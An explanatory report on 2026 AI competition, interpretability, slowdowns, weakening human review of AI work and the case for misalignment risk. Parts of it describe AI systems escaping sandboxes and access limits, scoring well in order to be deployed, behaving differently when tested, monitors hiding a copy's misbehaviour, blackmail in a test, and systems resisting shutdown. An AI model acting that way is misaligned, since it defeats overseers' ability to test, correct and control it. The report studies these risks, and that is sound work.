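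Anthropic publishes much of its research so that other developers will adopt its safety techniques. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt these techniques and copy practices that attract talented people. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

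This would make some of the shared benefit private, because the developer that does the research also gets the recruits. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't count the practices that spread this way. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think the company wants to hear about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to exert this pull, which speeds up the race it is trying to improve. Amodei acknowledges the tension but adds that the pull still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

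### What a developer gains by understanding its model

One argument that interpretability work greatly benefits the developer that does it is that it helps the developer fix its models. A developer that sees only a model's outputs can train against a bad answer, but the underlying fault may remain and show up elsewhere. In an experiment that Amodei described in 2025, one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hoped that the same tools would eventually let developers block jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden information out of a model, as a class, instead of having to discover them one at a time as they do now.

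Some customers need explanations too. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, a model that nobody can explain may be unusable however accurate it is. Amodei gave this example and said that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such industries. He wrote that competitors who didn't like that should invest more in it themselves. If he is right about the size of the market, competition gives developers a reason to do interpretability work.

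Interpretability methods give a developer a competitive advantage only while its rivals lack them, but the public gains most if every developer has them. A lender also needs a narrower explanation than a safety researcher does. It may have to tell an applicant that a low income led to the refusal, and a developer could support that without learning anything about how the model would behave if it could escape human control. Commercial demand could therefore fund a lot of interpretability work without answering questions about the most dangerous behavior.

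Avoiding disruptive incidents is another reason to study a model early. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at what it called "a real competitive cost", and it also gave up a planned release that month. A developer that found such problems before they caused trouble could avoid that delay. But interpretability would not necessarily have prevented the pause. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* traces it to several security failures, including one in which an agent got through a gap in the restrictions on its internet access. Ordinary security work could have closed that gap. Such incidents give developers a strong reason to invest in safety, but that money could go to better security instead of interpretability.

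### The target for 2027

The clearest public target for the field is in Amodei's 2025 essay, which set Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected his more ambitious "MRI for AI" to take longer. He feared it might come too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

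By December 2026, interpretability had become useful in audits, but its goal still looked distant. Even the researchers who built the Jacobian lens do not consider it enough to monitor a model, and their audit results don't show what share of a model's problems such tools can find. To estimate that share, researchers would have to plant many different faults, have auditors search for them without knowing what they are, and count how many the auditors miss. The planted faults might still be easier to find than those that arise naturally in training.

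AI capabilities have kept closer to Amodei's schedule than interpretability has. In the autumn, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin noted. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less effective, partly because models will become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. In September, Amodei listed interpretability among the things he wanted more time for, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

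His position on how to get that time has changed. In 2025 he compared AI progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. He thought it was too early to require companies to scan their models and asked governments for transparency rules instead. He hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimated in November 2026 that the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. He now wants regulators to have the power to block a model's training or release, and he argues for slowing AI progress directly.

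### Restraint and rivalry in 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the reasoning in the two-developer game, where a developer does worst if it studies its system and the other does not. The commitment would therefore be weakest in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues would expect the most danger.

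OpenAI slowed down only after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests. In August, the company paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release.

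Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. It shares its central phrase with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, whose site he linked to. He argued that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom", and that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. His plan had three steps:

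- Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its practices from the inside.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The governments that would have to help with the other two steps were less keen. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

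OpenAI's second pause came later that month. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship, after the model did worse in safety tests. Shelving a nearly finished product is expensive, so this is good evidence that competition does not always override a bad test result. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because a developer can reject a model for its behavior without understanding the cause. OpenAI also kept developing new models. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* pointed out that the company's November chart of training progress already included GPT-6.2 and another internal model.

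At the end of September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and Altman says the signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. But the accord is voluntary, so in the two-developer game it would add promises without adding a penalty for breaking them.

Competition doesn't always stop a developer from taking precautions that its rivals might not take. The best evidence is Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No safety or security incident had forced the delay, and the company said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had also paused general release of new frontier models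 until it got better at detecting misuse.

The delay may be of limited significance. Smaller-scale research continued during it, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Not everyone slowed down, either. Constantin reported that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. The stated purposes of the delay were security and alignment. Interpretability work may benefit from the extra weeks, but nobody has promised to spend any of that time on it.

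The people calling for restraint also have a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. xAI had meanwhile raised $20 billion to speed up its own development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, accused Amodei of proposing rules that only established companies could afford to follow. A leading company could want a slowdown for selfish reasons and still be right that nobody can safely slow down alone. Amodei says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

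### Limits that depend on understanding

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November links the pace of development to understanding more directly than any of the pauses did. He wants developers to agree on capability limits and not cross them until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A developer that spends more on understanding its models may now fall behind, but if every developer observed the limits, they would need that research to build more capable models.

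He suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's own data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

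The measure has serious gaps, most of which he acknowledges. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and OpenAI's scores are based on its internal code, which outsiders can't check. Letting a model reason in a chain of thought makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores even though the later model was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress.

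Publishing the scores also lets competitors see how far ahead OpenAI is. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some reason to worry about his choice, because in it teams that know a rival is close tend to take fewer safety precautions. But developers can't keep to a common limit if none of them knows how far along the others are, and the same researchers warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

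No other developer had publicly accepted OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki's proposal for industry AI limits when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported it. The proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). If developers decided when they understood their own models well enough, each would have a reason to set the standard low.

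Amodei's November essay proposes enforcing such limits by law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. An agency could extend the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, and could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce their limits. Some critics consider even Amodei's version too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

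Developers have started using embedded evaluators, but competition has limited their access. thezvi reports that companies don't give these evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who could see everything would be best placed to judge whether a company understands its model, but would also learn most of what the company's rivals would like to know.

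## How users come to approve work they cannot check

Organisations that use AI face a choice much like the one developers face before a release. They can take the time to understand what a system has produced, or use it without understanding it. The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the system's work and can reject it, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of this kind for high-risk systems. But AI can increase the amount of work to review much faster than a firm can find reviewers.

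### Twice the output, the same review hours

Suppose a software team spends 350 hours a week writing code and 50 reviewing it. A change takes 3.5 hours to write and half an hour to review, so the team finishes 100 changes a week and reviews them all properly. Then AI tools halve the writing time, and output doubles to 200 changes. With the same 50 hours for review, the team can spend 15 minutes on each change, or review half of them properly and approve the rest unread. If it insists on half an hour for every change, the queue grows by 100 changes a week, and after ten weeks a new change waits ten weeks for review.

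The team could instead move people from writing to reviewing. Each change would then take 1.75 + 0.5 = 2.25 hours, and the team would finish 400 / 2.25 ≈ 178 changes a week. A rival that kept its review at 50 hours would ship 200, so the team doing full review would ship 11% fewer changes.

That loss of output may be worth accepting, but it grows as the tools improve. If AI cut the writing time to a tenth of the original, the rival would ship 1,000 changes a week and the careful team about 471. Even if writing took no time, the careful team could ship at most 800, because it has 400 hours a week and checking each change takes half an hour.

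Unread changes can also cause trouble later. In the first case, the careful team comes out ahead if the rival has to spend more than about 39 hours a week on repairs that a review would have prevented. In the second, the threshold is about 185 hours. The repairs may come months after the sale.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using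 AI tools, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI probably doesn't explain all of this. The study's main estimate is that AI accounts for a factor of 1.46, though the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer doubled, because the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold.

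| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold over the same period.

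The company's code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. There may also be faults nobody has found, since a team only undoes a change after noticing something wrong with it. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one, because they had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code has become to maintain. An approval without comments is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say.

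Code review is also meant to help programmers learn how their colleagues' code works, which the record of reversals can't measure. Even if an automated reviewer found every bug, the staff would still know less about the system they are responsible for.

The company was unusually well suited to AI because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for the tools, so other firms may not double their output. But some of the same strain appears in open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as before.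 For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell below 30%. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, and Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention.

### Who reads the code at the AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These figures don't measure who makes the decisions, because AI-written code counts the same whether a programmer specified exactly what it should do and checked it, or asked for a result and accepted whatever came back.

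In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its research and development work. On the scale it used, from the research organisation Epoch AI, "lead" means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise in this sense without understanding what they approve.

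All these figures are self-reported. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to publish a high number, but also a reason to publish a low one if regulators are watching. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes any measure of how well its staff understand the work. The closest proxy is how often staff intervene, but a researcher can intervene because the output failed a test, without having read the code.

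The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models, and that he hardly looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and we don't know how typical they are.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and, at short notice, spend about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. They would have to explain the design, the code and the choices behind them without AI help. Between them, they would need to know every important part. If they failed, the company would hold back any release that depended on the work until they understood it.

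An auditor could learn a lot from a small sample of projects. If the staff don't understand a quarter of the projects, the chance that 17 randomly chosen audits all miss the problem is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If they don't understand one project in twenty, it takes 90 audits to reach the same confidence. No leading developer has tried this. Staff would not have to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry could do so.

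### Accepting bad advice and losing the skill to judge it

People can fail as reviewers even when they have enough time. One reason is over-reliance, also called automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice even when it is wrong. Another is loss of skill, which leaves a person less able to do the work without the system. An experienced programmer who approves a bad change out of over-reliance may still be able to find the fault when working without the AI, but a trainee who has never learned to find such faults will miss it either way.

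Researchers therefore need different tests for over-reliance and loss of skill. They measure over-reliance by giving people wrong advice and counting how often people follow it, and loss of skill by taking the AI away and seeing how well people do without it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people rely too much on the AI agents they supervise. These systems carry out many steps, such as editing files and running programs. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. People take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code which passes its tests is correct. These shortcuts are often reasonable, but they fail when the tests are wrong or the agent's report leaves something out.

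The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. It reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without the system. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. But the study was not randomized, so differences in the patients or the season could also explain some of the drop.

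A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
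|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, neither group's performance differed significantly between the start and the end. The AI had helped the inexperienced doctors only while it was on. It had not helped the experienced ones, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to become dependent on it. An editorial on a further study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls its results reassuring.

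The Polish and Norwegian results differ less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a modest decline in detection. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for growths was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Neither study followed doctors who had worked with AI for most of their careers.

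People who are still learning may have more to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with professional programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster at the task. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it.

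Again, one trial points the other way. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant, and those participants scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it. Most of that gain remained a week later. In both trials, how much people learned varied with how they used the AI. Programmers in the first trial who kept asking questions and thinking about the answers retained more than those who handed the task over. In the second, participants who asked for explanations made most of the gains, while those who had the assistant write for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

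Competitive firms tend to reward employees for handing tasks to an AI system rather than asking it for explanations, because explanations take time and a finished task can be shipped. Employees learn less this way, which affects review later, when the people now learning the work become the firm's reviewers.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the result in 1983 as an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine cases and leaves people the rare and difficult ones, for which they now get the least practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage can feed back into the AI. If a developer trains the system on approvals as signs of good work, a tired reviewer who approves whatever reads smoothly will teach it to write smoothly.

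### Votes that no longer decide anything

Even attentive and skilled reviewers may have little influence if the decision is no longer theirs. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe how that could happen. It centres on decisive coalitions, the sets of members who can settle a choice if they agree. Such a coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

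In this model, AI can reduce human influence in three ways. Organisations can remove people from decisions, count AI systems among those who decide, or let AI choose which options people see.

In a hypothetical committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a choice, which gives ten minimal coalitions. If the organisation abolishes two seats, any two of the remaining three people can decide, which gives three minimal coalitions. If it keeps five seats but gives some of them to AI systems, the ten coalitions divide as follows.

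| Seats | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI seat takes a fifth of the votes but removes six of the ten ways people could decide on their own. With three AI seats, the AI systems can decide without any people, who now need the support of at least one AI system to decide anything.

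The last mechanism, control of the shortlist, is harder to see. If people keep all five seats but an AI system draws up the shortlist, an option needs both three votes and a place on the list to win, so the system can veto any option by leaving it off. If the system can cut the list to one option and the committee has to choose something, the system alone decides the outcome. The directors of the appliance firm were close to this position when their only estimate of the cost of buying locally came from the purchasing system.

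Moon and Boudreaux define the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A firm with one human owner already meets this definition, so the measure is useful only with a record of who is in the coalition. The counts also don't show whose interests an AI member serves. A system that votes exactly as an absent shareholder would have takes less away from people than one that pursues its own aim.

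In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give it up, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complicated. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own because it falls both when reviewers stop paying attention and when the AI gets better.

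### Slowing people down on purpose

One way to tell these apart is to plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and her colleagues include this in a long list of measures meant to keep people able to supervise AI. Several of the measures add what Mitchell calls strategic friction. Reviewers might have to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. At a risky step, the system might prompt them to say what evidence would change their minds, or stop until they have verified something. Other measures, such as regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, protect skills over the longer term.

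Mitchell told CBS News that technology companies generally want their products to be frictionless, but that well-placed obstacles can draw attention to problems people would otherwise miss. Her case depends on that placement. If the software team with 200 changes a week spent ten extra minutes on each, it would need another 33 hours, equal to two-thirds of its whole review time. Spending the extra ten minutes on only the riskiest tenth would take little more than three hours. But someone has to decide which changes are risky, and if the team leaves that to an AI system, the system's output determines what people look at.

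Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt to AI agents as fast as the systems change. They also argue that learning how far to trust search engines was different, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to authorise each step. Their doubt is a prediction, and the case of the Norwegian doctors is some evidence that a modest tool need not do lasting harm. Better explanations from the AI would help, but tired people don't read those carefully either.

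Competition makes it hard to keep design features that curb users' over-reliance on AI. Early evidence suggests that users like a system less when it has these features, so a software maker that adds them may lose customers to one that doesn't. The firm that uses the software bears the burden every week but gets most of the benefit on the rare day when something goes badly wrong. Bodkin and colleagues expect similar pressure to weaken their audits. They think AI companies have some reason of their own to keep understanding what they build, but that the strongest protection is an outside requirement that binds all competitors.

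A firm can take the easier step of setting targets for review without waiting for its rivals. The company that doubled its output had set a target for merged pull requests, which measured the extra speed but not what happened to review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the output target, and deciding in advance which changes may be merged unread.

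## From unexamined systems to explicit misalignment

When a reviewer approves an AI system's work without reading it, the outcome depends on what the system was trying to do. If it was trying to do what the firm wanted, most of the unread work will be fine. The argument for explicit misalignment is that some systems will be trying to do something else, and that people will give them important work without noticing. It has five premises:

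1. Training can produce a system with a goal that nobody intended.
2. Such a system can still score well in training.
3. Tests of its behaviour then fail to distinguish it from a sound system.
4. Competition leads people to deploy it without better tests.
5. Capable systems with such goals cause serious harm.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion is 59% likely (0.9⁵). Someone who thinks each is 50% likely should put it at about 3%. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore lead to very different levels of alarm.

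### Learning the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, or reward. But several different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment in which an agent in a simple game earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting as many as possible always helped. When researchers tested the agent in a version with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

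The agent was still good at finding keys. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from ordinary incompetence in an unfamiliar situation. The distinction matters because a system that gets better at predicting the results of its actions should make fewer blunders, but if it has the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more effectively.

A game agent that collects too many keys is very different from a system with plans of its own. A language model might have only a loose collection of habits, with no goal that it pursues across situations. Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans towards a goal if it represents possible outcomes internally, predicts which plans would lead to them, and consistently chooses plans that lead to the outcomes it favours. They admit that nobody knows how far existing networks do this. But planning is an efficient way to do long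 and varied tasks, so developers who want systems that can do them will probably end up with systems that plan. This is a good reason to expect future systems to have goals, but it isn't evidence about how often those goals will be wrong.

### How a system with the wrong goal can score well

Christiano's *What failure looks like* treats training as a search through a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, that keeps the ones that score well. Some policies may happen to seek influence. An influence-seeking policy that understands the world well enough will score well in order to be deployed and trusted, so selecting for good performance does not remove it.

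Christiano doesn't know how often training would come across such policies. One reason to fear it would do so often is that many goals make influence useful, while far fewer match what the firm wants. A purchasing system whose goal was to fill warehouses with motors and one whose goal was to keep its score high forever would both benefit from staying in use and controlling a large budget.

Christiano finds it somewhat reassuring that training modifies one policy a little at a time instead of picking high-scoring policies at random. Early in training, a system is not sophisticated enough to score well by working out what its trainers want and supplying it for reasons of its own, so it does better by simply doing the task. By the time it is capable of that kind of deception, it may already be trying to do roughly the right thing.

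A system with roughly the right goal can still be trained to score higher. Suppose the purchasing system aims to buy cheap parts that arrive on time, but underestimates how much a late delivery costs the factory, and the directors mark it down for this. One small change to its weights would make it give higher priority to avoiding late deliveries. Another would make it give higher priority to avoiding whatever the directors mark down. Both changes lead to the same orders and the same higher score, so training on that score wouldn't favour the change the directors would want. A system that started with nearly the right goal could drift into influence-seeking this way.

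Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. He had no measurements to support these estimates. The likelihood also depends on developers, who can sometimes change training to make it easier for a well-meaning system to score well. With inoculation prompting, for example, they tell a model during training that it may exploit a loophole, so that it can get the reward without learning to disobey.

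### Wanting a high score and wanting power

A system can score well in training because it wants a high score, or because it wants power later and a high score helps it get there. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to use possibly misaligned AI safely, gives a reason to expect the first, simpler motive. A system with a secret long-term goal has to keep checking whether scoring well is still the best way to reach it. During training it always is, so the check never affects what the system does, and training may gradually remove it, leaving a system that simply wants to score well.

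Such a score-seeker should be easier to catch than a system that seeks long-term power. Suppose developers truthfully offer a system full control over its own training in a sealed environment. A score-seeker should give itself the maximum score, even if it knows that the developers may then not release it, because it cares only about the current task. A power-seeker should decline, because if it accepted, it would lose its chance of influence later. But the test works only if the system believes the offer, and it has good reason to suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

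The difference also affects whether developers can use one copy of a model to monitor another. A score-seeking monitor gets its reward for reporting bad behaviour and gains nothing by protecting the other copy. A monitor whose goal is to stay in use might not report bad behaviour, since a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

A score-seeker could still become dangerous if it had enough time. It would have almost no chance to take over the world if its score depended only on one short programming exercise. But if a developer scores it on the results of running a company for a year, seizing control of the company, or of whoever awards the score, might be the best way to get a high score. Redwood Research thinks it far from certain that systems with either motive will arise, and expects real systems to have less clear-cut motives.

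### When good behaviour stops being good evidence

A system can mislead a test without a long-term plan. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grab a ball with a claw. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human judges rewarded it because it appeared to have grabbed the ball. In another experiment, digital organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. They stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

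The problem gets worse when a system knows more about its own situation, including how developers train it and what they look for. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about such things. A system that could reliably apply this knowledge could misbehave only where it expected no one to check. Punishing the bad behaviour that testers find might then teach it which kinds they miss, and they couldn't tell from the outside whether it had improved or become subtler. In a mild example of how much a test result can depend on a system's awareness of being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers had made it less likely to recognise a test.

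But developers can keep some of their best checks out of training and use them only for evaluation, so that a system doesn't learn to pass them. They can also study older models that had similar faults, and watch for clumsy attempts to interfere with scoring. Redwood Research expects that these methods would probably reveal a score-seeker eventually, as long as developers didn't train against the methods themselves.

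Christiano replies that any such safeguard requires more knowledge than the system it checks has. Once AI systems can outthink people, developers will have to automate the checks, and the automated checkers could pick up the same faults in training. It is unclear when that would happen, and a checker with a different fault could still be useful. The claim that tests will fail therefore looks strong for a capable power-seeker with knowledge of how people will examine it, but much weaker for the score-seekers that developers may encounter first.

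### What a weaker audit lets through

A hypothetical example shows how much the quality of testing matters. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 AI systems are unsound, meaning that each has a dangerous goal nobody intended, and that an audit wrongly rejects 5% of the 99,000 sound systems and approves the other 94,050. If the audit catches 90% of the unsound systems, it approves the remaining 100, and about 0.11% of all approved systems (100/94,150) are unsound. If it catches only 20%, it approves 800, and the share rises to about 0.84% (800/94,850).

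| Audit | Unsound systems per 500 approved | Chance that at least one of 500 is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 99% |
| Catches 20% | 4.2 | 99% |
| Catches 90% | 0.5 | 41% |

The weaker audit is barely better than none, but customers would still see 500 approved systems.

The last column assumes that the 500 systems are independent, but many customers use copies of the same few models. If all 500 were copies of one model, they would all be sound or all be unsound. The average number of unsound systems would be the same, but with the weaker audit there would be a 0.84% chance that all 500 were unsound.

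Even the better audit rejects 900 unsound systems and 4,950 sound ones, so about 85% of its rejections are mistakes. A developer whose model fails the audit can reasonably suspect a false alarm, and it is tempting to act on that suspicion when a rival is about to release a competing model. Redwood Research describes a triple bind in which a developer has to release a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race.

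Training against the warning signs can ruin the audit. Suppose each round of retraining leaves the unsound goal in place and gives the system another 10% chance of passing. After five attempts, about 41% of unsound systems (1 − 0.9⁵) will have passed, so an audit that catches 90% on the first attempt catches only 59% over five. If developers kept retraining until every system passed, the audit would catch none.

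Competition doesn't always push in this direction. Customers don't want systems that sabotage their work, public failures are expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 over safety concerns. But these pressures work best when the misbehaviour is visible. Customers have no reason to complain about a system that does excellent work until it has a chance to gain more by misbehaving. Christiano also feared that society might not accept the burden of better precautions until after a clear warning. If developers are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one to provide that warning.

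### From a bad goal to a catastrophe

Ngo and colleagues argue that highly capable systems with unintended goals would probably acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown, because these help with many goals. Whether this causes serious harm depends on how much authority the systems have. A game agent that hoards keys is harmless, and the police could deal with a single fraudulent purchasing system.

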